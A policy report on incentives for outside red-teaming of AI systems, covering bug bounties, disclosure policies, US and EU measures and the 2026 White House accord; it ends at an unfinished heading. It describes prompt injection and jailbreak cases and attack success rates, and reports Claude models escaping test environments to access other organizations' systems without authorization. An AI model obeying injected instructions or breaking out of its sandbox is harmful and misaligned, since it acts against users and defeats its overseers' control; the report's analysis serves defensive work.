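# Incentives for External Red-Teaming and Government–University Partnerships for Testing AI Systems

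## What external red-teaming is and why it needs incentives

In external red-teaming, people outside an AI developer deliberately try to make its system fail or break its rules so that the developer can fix the failure. The testers may be security professionals, academics or hobbyists, and they may work for a fee, for a prize or for nothing. Governments and developers encourage them in several ways. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for valid reports of flaws. A disclosure policy is a published statement of what outsiders may test, how they should report a flaw and what the organization will do in return. Other approaches include public contests and partnerships in which government bodies and universities test systems together. These incentives are needed because outside testing takes the tester's time and sometimes carries legal risk, while most of the benefit goes to other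 people.

### From war games to AI

The term "red-teaming" comes from the military. In 1812 the Prussian army adopted a tabletop war game in which blue pieces stood for its own forces and red pieces for the enemy (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, 2025). In the RAND Corporation's Cold War simulations for the US government, the red team played the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency brought the practice to computers in the 1980s, when independent evaluators began imitating attackers to find weaknesses in classified systems. When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, few people in AI knew the term unless they had worked in the military or in security. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time.

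The term "red-teaming" has come to be used more loosely. According to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), a red team models an adversary and maps what that adversary could exploit, whereas penetration testers are hired experts who look for holes in a computer system. Much of what is now called AI red-teaming is closer to penetration testing, and Majumdar and colleagues criticize it for concentrating on the model and neglecting the surrounding products, people and procedures. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) describes the term's meaning as still "fuzzy". A sponsor who contracts for red-teaming therefore has to specify what the testers will attack and what counts as success.

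The phrase also has two quite different senses, which *Red Teaming with Artificial Intelligence-Driven Cyberattacks* (2025) separates: testing AI systems, and using AI to carry out attacks on other technical systems. When a researcher uses an AI model to find a hole in a web browser, the browser's maker has something to fix. When a researcher gets the AI model itself to break its developer's rules, the AI developer has something to fix, and this is the work that external red-teaming programs for AI pay for. (A tester may of course use one AI model to attack another. What matters is which system has the flaw.)

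### What testers look for

"Flaw" is the broadest term for what testers find. It means any condition or behavior that lets an AI system violate a safety, security or use policy. In *FLARE-AI*, a proposal for a common system for reporting AI flaws, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) stress that a flaw need not involve a malicious person or have hurt anyone yet. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could exploit.

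A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce output its developer has forbidden. For example, a publisher might forbid its reading assistant to give away the endings of novels, and a pupil might find a wording that gets it to reveal one anyway. That failure harms nobody, but the same kind of failure matters much more when the forbidden material is dangerous.

An indirect prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material that an AI agent reads, intended to make the agent act against its user. (An agent is an AI model that carries out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser.) Tom's Hardware's *LinkedIn user hides AI prompt injection in bio* describes a case from May 2026. A programmer, tired of automated messages from recruiters, put an instruction in his LinkedIn profile for any AI that read it. A recruiter's system followed the instruction, addressing him as "My Lord"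 and pitching him a job in something like Old English, though the recruiter had not asked for this style.

Biased output treats groups of people differently without good reason. An image-cropping tool would be biased if it kept some groups' faces in the frame more often than others'. In July 2021 Twitter offered bounties to researchers who could find biases in its own cropping algorithm (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, 2021). Bias can do serious harm. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) cites the discovery of racial bias in a widely used algorithm that affected millions of patients. That harm required no attacker, so a program that pays only for vulnerabilities would miss it.

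### How AI flaws differ from software bugs

Whether AI flaws differ in kind from ordinary software flaws is an open question, according to *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025). The argument that they do starts with how the systems are made. Programmers write ordinary software as explicit instructions, and the typical bug is a specific mistake in them, such as a failure to check what a user typed into a form. A programmer can fix it by changing a few lines. An AI model instead runs on probabilistic rules learned from huge quantities of data. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) points out that when such a model fails, the cause is often hard to find, and that some failures emerge only in rare situations that nobody knew to look for.

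The same attack can therefore work on one try and fail on the next. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports tests of this by CAISI (since renamed CAISSI), the US government's AI testing center within NIST, the federal standards agency. Its staff used indirect prompt injection to try to make an agent carry out five malicious tasks. On average, 57% of attacks worked when tried once, and 80% worked at least once when tried 25 times. (If every attempt had had an independent 57% chance, each attack would almost certainly have worked at least once in 25 tries, so some attacks must have had almost no chance.) If an employee of a bounty program tries a reported attack once and it fails, the report may still be correct.

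Fixes also tend to be partial. The model in CAISI's tests, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor had. In one test environment, the strongest of those attacks worked only 11% of the time. Then CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models and funds outside research, developed new attacks specifically for it. The best of them worked 81% of the time on tasks that the team had held back for the test. The model is now two years old, so these figures are no guide to current models, but they show that a good score against known attacks may be a poor measure of resistance to new ones.

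The way language models process text gives a reason to expect this for prompt injection. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, compares it with SQL injection, a web vulnerability in which an attacker types text into a form and the database runs it as a command. Programmers learned to prevent this by passing commands and data to the database separately, so that it cannot mistake one for the other. A language model receives both in a single stream of text and predicts what comes next. Its developer can train it to prioritize some parts of the stream but cannot guarantee that it will. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and that designers should limit what an agent can do once an attack has succeeded.

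Sinha and colleagues point out that ordinary software has unpatchable flaws too. Their examples are Spectre, a class of vulnerabilities in modern processors, and the protocol that routes traffic across the internet, which is insecure by design and too entrenched to replace. Security teams manage both by blocking the specific attacks they know, making new ones harder to carry out, and adding further layers of defense. The difference is therefore probably one of degree, with unpatchable flaws common in AI but exceptional in other software. That difference still changes what a developer can honestly promise a tester in return for a report.

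The most important difference for policy may be that one flaw can affect several companies' models. The best evidence comes from a three-week public contest run by Gray Swan, a company that organizes AI red-teaming. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organizers then reran a selection of the successful attacks on all the models. The 44 attacks in the selection that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. One family of 63 nearly identical attacks succeeded across nine models and 21 of the 41 test scenarios.

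Attacks transferred mostly from stronger models to weaker ones. None of the selected attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Many attacks also failed when the organizers reran them on the same model they had beaten, although at least half of the reruns succeeded for the Claude and GPT models. These results call for some caution because participants could adapt a trick from one model to the next during the contest, which may inflate the apparent overlap, and because they knew more about their targets than a real attacker usually would. Still, a tester who breaks a strong model has quite likely found a weakness that other developers need to know about.

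### Why too little outside testing happens

Developers already have strong reasons to test their own systems. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* lists "enormous financial, reputational, and regulatory incentives" that have pushed companies to set up red teams quickly. It is therefore not obvious that testing calls for policy rather than being left to developers.

In-house teams cannot find everything. Longpre and colleagues argue that developers miss critical flaws especially when people use a system in unplanned ways, and that outsiders bring knowledge of other subjects, new methods, independence and greater numbers. But Brundage and colleagues wrote in 2020 that there was "too little incentive, and no formal process" for outsiders to look for bias and safety problems and report them.

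A researcher may spend weeks on a flaw in an AI system and get a publication or a thank-you note in return. The system's users and anyone else the flaw could have hurt also benefit, but they have no way to pay the researcher. Economists call this kind of benefit an externality, and it usually leads people to do less of an activity than would be worthwhile for everyone together. The problem is worse when a flaw affects several companies. Longpre and colleagues observe that companies do not by default pass on the reports they receive, so the finder has to report to each one separately. A developer who pays for such a report also buys something partly useful to its competitors, so each developer has a reason to offer less than the finding is worth to the industry as a whole.

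The developer may prefer not to disclose problems. Brundage and colleagues argue this about incidents, cases where an AI system has caused or could cause harm, because publishing one embarrasses the company while the lessons mostly benefit others. Avin and colleagues call this a classic collective action problem, since a company has even less reason to disclose incidents if it doubts that its competitors will. The argument is weaker for flaws that outsiders report privately, because the developer can fix them before they become public. But a developer who invites outsiders in still loses some control over what becomes known.

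External testers also face obstacles. Much of what the public knows about harm from AI comes from academics and investigative journalists, who, according to Avin and colleagues, have limited access to the systems they study and often hostile relations with the developers. Testers may fear a lawsuit or a suspended account unless the developer has promised not to respond in these ways, a promise known as safe harbor. Their pay is uncertain because they cannot know in advance whether their work will produce a valid finding. Some have nowhere to send a report: 36% of the AI vendors covered by *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* had no disclosure channel. Even experienced AI researchers have trouble finding the channels that do exist, according to Longpre and colleagues, who see this as one reason many jailbreaks end up on social media.

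None of these authors measured the shortfall. Their reasoning from incentives is good, but it cannot show how much testing is missing or how much of the gap money would close. Brundage and colleagues cite the many millions of dollars that software companies have paid in bounties as some evidence that people will report problems directly if paid. The payments support that claim, but they don't show how many of the same flaws would have come to light anyway, as the racial bias in the patient algorithm did without any bounty.

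### The proposals of 2018 and 2020

The idea of paying outsiders to find AI flaws is older than ChatGPT. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) discussed it, mostly as a list of questions, in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report that grew out of a February 2017 workshop in Oxford. They recommended extensive red-teaming and asked who should do it and how to give them an incentive. They noted that some software vendors already paid for vulnerability reports, and wondered whether the practice would spread to AI. They also asked whether third parties such as governments, charities or philanthropists could offer bounties when the vendor was unwilling or unable to. Their example was popular machine-learning software from universities or open-source projects, where there may be no company to pay.

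Two of their other questions are still relevant. They asked what the equivalent of "patching" would be for an AI system, and whether everyone should presume AI systems vulnerable until someone proves them secure, in which case disclosing each new flaw privately would have little point.

In 2020, Brundage and 58 co-authors from universities, companies and research institutes recommended that AI developers pilot "bias and safety bounties", which would extend bug bounties beyond security. They thought it could make sense to pay for information about a flaw even if it had no ready fix, since accurate documentation helps people who rely on the system. They also listed questions to settle first, which program designers still face: how much to pay for flaws of different severity, how to judge submissions, when to disclose flaws, and how to handle fixes.

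Also on the list was avoiding perverse incentives, since a badly specified bounty could draw talented people into work of little value. The 2020 report also warned that the community of bounty hunters might be too small to give much assurance, and that some flaws would stay hidden even with a bounty on them, so an unclaimed reward would not prove that a system was safe. Avin and colleagues, several of whom had worked on that report, added in 2021 that bounties should not shift the burden away from developers, who ought to put more resources into finding problems before release. They also noted that software bug bounties had grown out of an antagonistic relationship between vendors and outside researchers, which suggests that any hostility from AI developers today need not rule out similar programs.

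### The four kinds of actor and what they want

Any program has to work for developers, testers, regulators and research institutions, and they want different things from it.

A developer wants to hear about flaws early and in private, with enough detail to reproduce them. When Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, developers said that a model's name is rarely enough and that they also need the version, the product or access route the tester used, and the tester's location, which can affect which laws apply. A developer may also want to tell customers that outsiders have tested its product, but making that claim takes less work than arranging testing that would justify it.

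Testers want pay or credit, legal protection, and access to the system. They also want little paperwork. In the same consultation, they asked for short, simple forms, while the recipients of reports asked for comprehensive ones. Long forms discourage reporting, but engineers can do little with a one-sentence complaint.

A regulator, or a government testing body such as UK AISI, wants evidence that does not depend on the developer's own claims and that allows comparison between companies. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* says the US center helped analyze the Gray Swan contest and in return receives contest data, including attack strategies, which it plans to use to improve its own security tests. Research institutions want access, data and the freedom to publish. They often lack the computing power to check a large developer's claims, and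 Brundage and colleagues wanted governments to pay for that computing power. Research institutions are most likely to disagree with developers over when to publish, because developers would rather fix a flaw before publication.

The Gray Swan contest shows one way to divide the results. Each participating developer received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, which anyone can download, while UK AISI and CAISI received the full set. Outside researchers got the testing software and 95 attacks on a single open-weight model, none of which had worked on a closed model. They could also ask the organizers to run the full benchmark for them. Dziemian and colleagues did not publish the remaining attacks. UK AISI and several of the developers had sponsored the contest, and employees of some of those developers co-wrote the paper, so the terms presumably suited the companies as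 well as the governments.

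## Choosing the policy instrument: laws, procurement, pledges and public funding

A government that wants more outside testing of AI systems can require it by law, make it a condition of public contracts, pay for it directly, ask companies to pledge it, or offer protection from lawsuits in exchange for it. The table shows what each option usually involves, though the wording of a particular law or contract can change any entry.

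| Instrument | Who pays | Whom it binds | What outsiders test | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal requirement | Usually the developer | Every developer the law covers | The risks the law names | The regulator, and the public if the law requires publication |
| Condition of purchase | The developer, who may raise the price to cover it | Companies that want the contract | The product the government is buying | The purchasing agency |
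| Direct funding | Taxpayers | Nobody, unless a developer agrees to give access | Whatever the funder chooses and can get access to | Whoever the funder decides |
| Voluntary pledge | The developer | The signatories, without legal force | Whatever the signatories agreed to | Usually the company alone |
| Relief from liability | People who lose the right to sue | Whoever accepts the terms | Whatever the terms specify | Depends on the terms |

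Any of these instruments can fail if testers lack access to the models. Developers decide who may use their models and on what terms, so public funding for testing achieves little if a company's terms of service forbid the tests. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, a policy proposal for the US-based Federation of American Scientists (FAS), that the leading companies' terms forbade research into safety flaws.

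### Public money for bounties and hackathons

The main US provision on bounties for AI flaws is section 1542 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2024, the annual law that sets policy for the Department of Defense. The United States Congress's *FY2024 NDAA, Title XV, Subtitle E ("Artificial Intelligence")* (2023) gave the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office 180 days, until June 2024, to develop a bug bounty program. The program was to cover "foundational" models that the department was building into its operations. The act defines these as generative models trained on broad, unlabeled data and usable for many tasks, including the language models behind chatbots.

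Under the act, the office "shall develop" a bounty program if money is available and "may carry out" what it has developed, so it could comply by writing a plan and never using it. The section sets aside no money for the program and does not require the office to publish anything. The only report it requires is a briefing to the defense committees of Congress within a year. The department may also put a model into service without running the program on it.

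As of December 2026, there appears to be no public report of a bounty program set up under section 1542. The office may have briefed Congress privately on a plan it never carried out, which the law would allow.

The Pentagon did run similar exercises, but the act should not be credited with them because planning began before it passed. *CDAO Issues Industry Call for AI Bias Bounty Program* (Edwards, 2023) reported in July 2023 that the CDAO was looking for companies to help run a bounty for biased AI output. Congress enacted section 1542 that December. According to Akin Gump's *CDAO Launches First DOD AI Bias Bounty* (2024), the first of two planned bounties ran from January 29 to February 27, 2024, and aimed to find unknown risks in large language models.

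For a later pilot in military medicine, the office brought in Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organizes public tests of AI. More than 200 people, including clinicians and health analysts from the armed forces, compared three language models on summarizing clinical notes and answering medical questions as a chatbot. Nextgov/FCW's *DOD announces completion of pilot to identify medical AI vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that they found more than 800 "potential vulnerabilities and biases". This count of what testers flagged doesn't show how many problems were real, duplicated or fixed, so it is weak evidence that the systems became safer.

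The pilot is more useful as a model of recruitment. According to the Pentagon's announcement, reposted in OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*, an exercise in spring 2024 used a financial bounty, but people also have other reasons to join, such as wanting to try new technology and possibly benefiting later from a better system. A hospital system or a tax office could recruit testers from the staff who will have to use the product, since they would know what a dangerous answer looks like. These testers would not work for the developer, but they would work for the buyer, which may want to adopt the product quickly. A Pentagon spokesperson told the news site DefenseScoop that the pilot complemented the work of another unit, whose job was to speed up adoption of generative AI.

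Klyman and colleagues wanted Congress to widen section 1542. They read the program as covering only security vulnerabilities, though the section does not define a "bug". Their draft for the fiscal 2025 act would have added "unsafe model behaviors". In a case like the medical chatbot, a bounty limited to security would pay for a report that a stranger could make the chatbot reveal a patient's file, but not for a report that it recommended a dangerous dose to a patient who asked an ordinary question.

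They argued that companies had little reason to reward research that exposed safety flaws, while the government was about to become a major customer for the same systems. They also expected that "even small incentives can go a long way", since thousands of researchers could demonstrate such flaws. They gave no figures for how many would respond or at what price, so this is a reasonable guess.

A more basic weakness of the draft is that it copies the structure of section 1542. The office "shall expand" its program, again if money is available, and "may carry out" the result. Passing the text unchanged would not have guaranteed any payments. It is unclear whether Congress took up the draft.

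The next federal proposal for outside testing was a hackathon, a short event at which participants work intensively on a problem. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (July 2025) recommends that the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Science Foundation and CAISSI (then still CAISI) organize it with academic partners. They would invite leading American academics to look for security vulnerabilities in AI systems, and to check how transparent and effective the systems are and how well operators can control their use.

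The plan contains little else on this subject beyond that single recommendation, which does not name a lead agency, a budget, a date, a prize or the systems that participants would attack. It also leaves open whether anyone would publish the findings. *Understanding the US AI Action Plan*, a response from Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include companies and civil society groups, said it was unclear how agencies would carry out many of the plan's recommendations.

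It is also unclear whether the hackathon has taken place. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) reviewed the plan's 103 recommendations up to August 27, 2026. Its summary of agency actions includes model evaluations, new standards, grants and requests for information, but no hackathon. The summary is too short and general to rule one out.

A hackathon tests only the model version available that week, and developers update their models throughout the year. A standing bounty also covers later versions. However, a hackathon limits access to a known group of academics on a fixed date, which is easier for an agency to negotiate with a nervous developer than year-round access for everyone.

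### Testing as a condition of sale

A government that buys AI systems can refuse to buy untested ones. It can do this with a contract clause, without creating a new regulator, and companies that object to the clause can sell to other customers.

Section 1542 contains a weak version of such a clause. It requires the Secretary of Defense to ensure, "as may be appropriate", that the department's contracts allow for participation in the bounty program. Without such a term, the Pentagon might buy a model whose supplier would not let outsiders attack it. But "as may be appropriate" lets the department decide when the term applies, and a procurement officer who needs a product quickly has little reason to insist on it.

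Another FAS proposal, *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, recommends a stricter condition, with standard safety thresholds during the Pentagon's procurement cycle and red-teaming before deployment. If every bidder had to meet the same thresholds, the department could compare suppliers more easily than when each one chooses its own tests.

Other procurement measures set requirements for products or reporting but do not provide for outside testing. The 2025 AI Action Plan would limit federal contracts for frontier language models to developers whose systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias", but it does not specify who would check. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, October 2026) describes a bill that would have the Secretary of Defense create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance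 for large AI contractors. Reporting requirements are useful, but the main purpose of outside testing is to find problems that a company doesn't know about and so can't report.

A purchasing condition covers only the products the government buys. What testers learn may matter well beyond those products, because an attack that works on one model often works on others, as the Gray Swan contest showed. A military buyer in particular has reasons to keep its findings secret. The contract should therefore state whether the agency may tell other developers about a flaw, since the supplier will probably object once testers have found an embarrassing one.

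### Requiring evaluation by law: the European Union

The EU has gone furthest toward a mandate. Its AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning risks of large-scale harm from a model's most powerful capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks. A voluntary code of practice describes how providers can meet these duties, but the Act binds them whether or not they sign it.

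The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, published on July 7, 2026, summarizes the code's terms on outside testing. Besides doing their own evaluations, providers must have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" examine their models for systemic risks and assess the safeguards against them. The providers presumably pay for this work. They must then give any available reports from the evaluators to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for supervising AI, along with their own report on the model. Giving these reports to the AI Office does not make them public, so researchers and customers may learn nothing from them.

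Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models. It can demand information, require a provider to reduce a risk, and request access to a model to evaluate it. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or ask it to restrict or withdraw a model. The power to request access matters most for testing, because it means the Commission doesn't have to rely on an evaluator the provider picked.

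The EU is short of evaluators. The Commission says that most of the leading organizations that test models before release are based outside the EU, and that bringing some of that expertise inside is urgent. In July 2026, it was still planning to propose criteria for who counts as a suitable evaluator under the code. It also plans to fund an EU evaluation capacity, but not until 2027. That body must cover cybersecurity and will evaluate models and safeguards, but it will not certify that providers comply with the law.

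The duty to use qualified evaluators came before any official criteria for who qualifies. In the meantime, a provider could choose an undemanding evaluator, or two providers could hire good evaluators whose methods don't match. Reports to the AI Office that nobody can compare would be a warning sign. The Commission's criteria should help if they specify methods as well as credentials.

The July plan also includes a testing platform that the EU's cybersecurity agency and the Commission's research center are due to develop by the end of 2026. Users will use it to test how well AI tools defend networks. The Commission does not intend the platform for checking whether a model complies with the AI Act.

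### Protection from lawsuits as payment

Relief from liability can go to testers or to developers. Klyman and colleagues asked Congress to give it to testers by protecting good-faith AI research as part of a bill on access to platform data. Such a safe harbor removes a legal risk of testing but doesn't pay anyone to do it.

A government could also offer legal protection to developers that admit outside testers and fix the problems they find. These developers would face fewer or smaller lawsuits if their systems later caused harm. Section 1542 does not offer this. In principle, such protection appeals to legislatures because it needs no budget, but injured people could no longer recover their full losses. Companies would also have a reason to buy the easiest test that earned the protection. To prevent that, the law would have to define an adequate test and an adequate tester. The Commission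 faces the same problem with its mandate.

### Voluntary pledges and the White House accord

The US government has relied mainly on pledges. In July 2023, leading AI companies promised at the White House to give outsiders incentives to find and report problems in their systems. By June 2024, Klyman and two colleagues judged that few of the companies had done so. Some paid for reports of security flaws, but few strongly encouraged outside safety research or gave researchers firm protection. The three were arguing for legislation, which gave them a reason to be strict. But the promise was loose enough that a company with a small security bounty could claim to have kept it.

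An executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 created another voluntary arrangement. Newsday (2026) reported that developers may let the federal government examine the national security risks of their most advanced systems for up to a month before release. The framework for these reviews was confidential, and in September a coalition of advocates asked the president to publish it. The *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) argues that the framework "must be public". Unless it is published, outsiders cannot tell what the government looks for or whether a model did well.

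The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on September 29, 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI in general.) Leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the two-page document. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from breaking into other systems.
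- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it identifies.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. However, the accord's text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

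It also had no dates until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed on a timetable with the government's AI task force. (SpaceX has replaced xAI, its AI business, on the list of companies.) By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a meeting of the board committee that reviews compliance.

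The timetable makes the accord easier to check than the 2023 pledge, since by January a company will either have hired an auditor or not. But as Stan points out, the accord sets no date for the auditors to finish. Each company also sets the standards its auditor applies, and may hire the auditor a month before settling them. Even if all six audits are thorough, readers may therefore be unable to tell which company is safer. The auditor reports to the board committee, and Mascellino's account of the accord mentions no duty to report to anyone else.

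### How an audit differs from an open invitation

The accord's auditors will do a different job from the testers in a bounty or a contest. An auditor of internal controls starts with the safeguards a company says it has and checks whether they exist and work. This requires access to the company's records, staff and systems. The auditor then gives an overall opinion, and the company pays for it whether or not the auditor finds anything wrong.

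In an open invitation, anyone who meets the rules may try to make the product fail by any means the rules allow, usually with no more access than a customer has. Participants report individual failures, but nobody gives an opinion on the system as a whole. If the invitation is a bounty, the sponsor pays only for valid reports.

Suppose a company has a monitor to alert staff when an AI agent tries to send customer data outside the company. An auditor would check that the monitor is switched on, that alerts reach a person, and that staff dealt with last month's alerts. The monitor could pass all these checks and still miss a way of leaking data that its designers never thought of. Bounty hunters might find it, because they get paid for results and have no list to follow.

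Auditors have an advantage over the public in checking a company's internal test environments. Mascellino reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organizations' systems without authorization. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed testing incidents. Members of the public cannot probe such environments, and a company would be unwise to invite them to, so someone with inside access has to check whether models can get out of them.

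Audits and red-teaming can overlap. The accord allows for an "auditor or evaluator", who could go beyond inspecting the controls and hire a red team to attack them. Readers of the eventual audits should therefore check whether anyone tried to defeat the safeguards or only confirmed that they were in place. A company that describes an inspection alone as "independent testing" is overstating what was done.

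### Mandates and voluntary schemes

People who favor a mandate make two main arguments, coverage and comparability. A pledge binds only those who sign it, and the companies that most need outside testing may be the least likely to sign. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the accord's six signatories. A law can require every developer of a certain kind of model to test for the same risks, so that a regulator can tell whose safeguards are weaker. Klyman and colleagues report that several companies had indicated they would not change their policies on outside research until the government compelled them. Legal departments avoid risk and will often advise against letting testers in when the company has no obligation to do so.

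The main arguments for voluntary schemes are speed and cooperation. The 2025 AI Action Plan warns against smothering AI in bureaucracy "at this early stage". Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president presented the accord as reflecting a preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The timelines give some support to the argument about speed. The accord's signatories agreed to hire auditors within about three months of signing. The EU passed its AI Act in 2024 but could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models until August 2026, and it expects to have its own evaluation capacity in 2027.

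A supporter of mandates would reply that speed should be measured by how long it takes to complete a test, not to hire an auditor. The accord's speed is unknown by that measure because it sets no completion date. Companies signed the 2023 pledge quickly, but evidence from Klyman and colleagues suggests they were slow to change what they did.

Testers do better work when a developer's engineers explain the system and help reproduce failures, but a company that expects a fine for each flaw has a reason to hold back. Supporters of mandates can reply that voluntary cooperation ends when the findings become expensive. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves", and a company that polices itself can also decide when to stop. The EU's rules somewhat reduce the incentive to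 hold back, because they punish companies for failing to manage risks rather than for the discovery of a flaw. There is no good evidence yet on whether companies tell evaluators less under the EU's rules than under the accord, as enforcement began only in August.

Mandates could also write into law a method of testing that soon goes out of date. The EU tries to avoid this by keeping the general duty in the Act and putting the details in the code and the criteria for evaluators, which officials can revise without a new law. This should work reasonably well, though it leaves companies unsure for a time about what they must do.

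Much of the disagreement is over whether the main obstacle is unwilling companies or a shortage of competent evaluators. If companies are unwilling to let outsiders test their systems, pledges will achieve little and a mandate is worth its delays. If competent evaluators are scarce, a mandate will mostly produce poor tests that satisfy the law, so public money for training and equipping evaluators should come first. There is evidence of both problems. Klyman and colleagues describe unwilling companies, and the Commission describes a shortage of evaluators in Europe. A sensible order might be to fund evaluators now, use pledges to find out which tests are informative, and then write those tests into law.

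Legal force alone does not ensure that testing happens. Section 1542, although enacted by Congress, has apparently produced less visible testing than the Pentagon's own bias bounty, which no statute required. The section's drafters left the decisive step optional. A law, contract or pledge is more likely to lead to testing if it names who must give testers access, when the testing must finish, and who outside the company will receive the findings. The accord's December timetable specifies none of these for the audit itself. The quickest improvement would be for the six companies to add them when they announce their auditors.

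## Deciding which flaws count

In 2021, Twitter held a contest for finding bias in its image-cropping algorithm. Its *Algorithmic bias bounty challenge* (2021) told participants not to send their findings to the company's ordinary bug bounty, where staff would close them as "Not Applicable". Larger rewards would not have changed that, so a sponsor should settle a program's scope before its budget. The scope states which products outsiders may test and which kinds of flaw the sponsor will accept. Most of the disagreement is about which kinds to accept.

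### What AI vendors accept

The best evidence on current practice is *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, a study by three researchers at the University of Edinburgh. They compiled companies from product lists published by Gartner, a market research firm, for nine categories of AI. After merging duplicates, they had 264 companies, including model developers and makers of AI apps but not firms that had only added a chatbot to their website. They looked for each company's disclosure policy on the main bounty platforms, in the standard file where websites list security contacts, on the company's own site and through web searches.

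The researchers found some kind of policy or contact for 168 of the 264 vendors and nothing for the other 96 (36%). About 40% of vendors ran a bounty, 16% accepted reports without paying, and 8% gave only a contact address. Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI flaws, though the share among model providers was 48%.

The researchers then counted how often these policies put each type of flaw in or out of scope. (Two of them independently coded a sample of 100 passages and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement.)

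| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (stealing a model's design or parameters) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Data poisoning (tampering with training data) | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (false output presented as fact) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

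The study also gives 17% for hallucination, but its counts give 14%. All these percentages are based on few mentions. For jailbreaking, three of the 264 vendors explicitly accepted jailbreaks, eight explicitly refused them, and the rest didn't mention them.

Vendors were most willing to accept flaws that their policies described by outcome, such as one customer reading another's data, and these were in scope 91% of the time. A policy's wording can therefore matter as much as the attack. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, Google's AI bounty of October 2025 excludes prompt injections and jailbreaks but includes attacks that change a victim's account or leak sensitive information. Presumably a tester who did either through a prompt injection would still qualify.

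The Edinburgh researchers sorted the vendors into three profiles:

- **Proactive (46 vendors, 17%).** These vendors tell testers how to report AI flaws. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, actively encourage such reports and explain what they want. Another 29 simply add AI products or flaws to their existing lists, and eight send AI reports to a separate, unpaid channel.
- **Silent (115 vendors, 44%).** These have a policy or contact that doesn't mention AI. They may still act on a report. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, fixed a prompt injection although its policy had nothing on the subject.
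- **Restrictive (103 vendors, 39%).** This group consists of the 96 vendors with no channel and seven that refuse AI reports outright.

The policies date from 2025 or earlier, and some vendors have since changed theirs. OpenAI, for example, was in the group with a separate unpaid channel but opened a paid safety bounty in March 2026.

To see whether the policies matched what goes wrong in practice, the researchers examined 320 incidents involving 47 of the vendors, drawn from a public database that runs to the end of 2024. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of the incidents, and misinformation made up 15%. Security flaws and models that were not capable or robust enough together made up 29%. The researchers also classified 260 papers published at four security conferences between 2020 and 2024, more than half of which dealt with poisoning, model extraction, or inputs altered to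 fool a model. Vendors' scopes therefore matched the research more closely than the incidents, though a sample of security conferences was bound to favor technical attacks.

Vendors also tended to be late in accepting reports of new kinds of attack. Academics published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no vendor stated that it accepted such reports until 2023, when Google and Microsoft did. The gap was much shorter for prompt injection, which the software company Asana put in scope in 2020.

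### The dispute over harmful content

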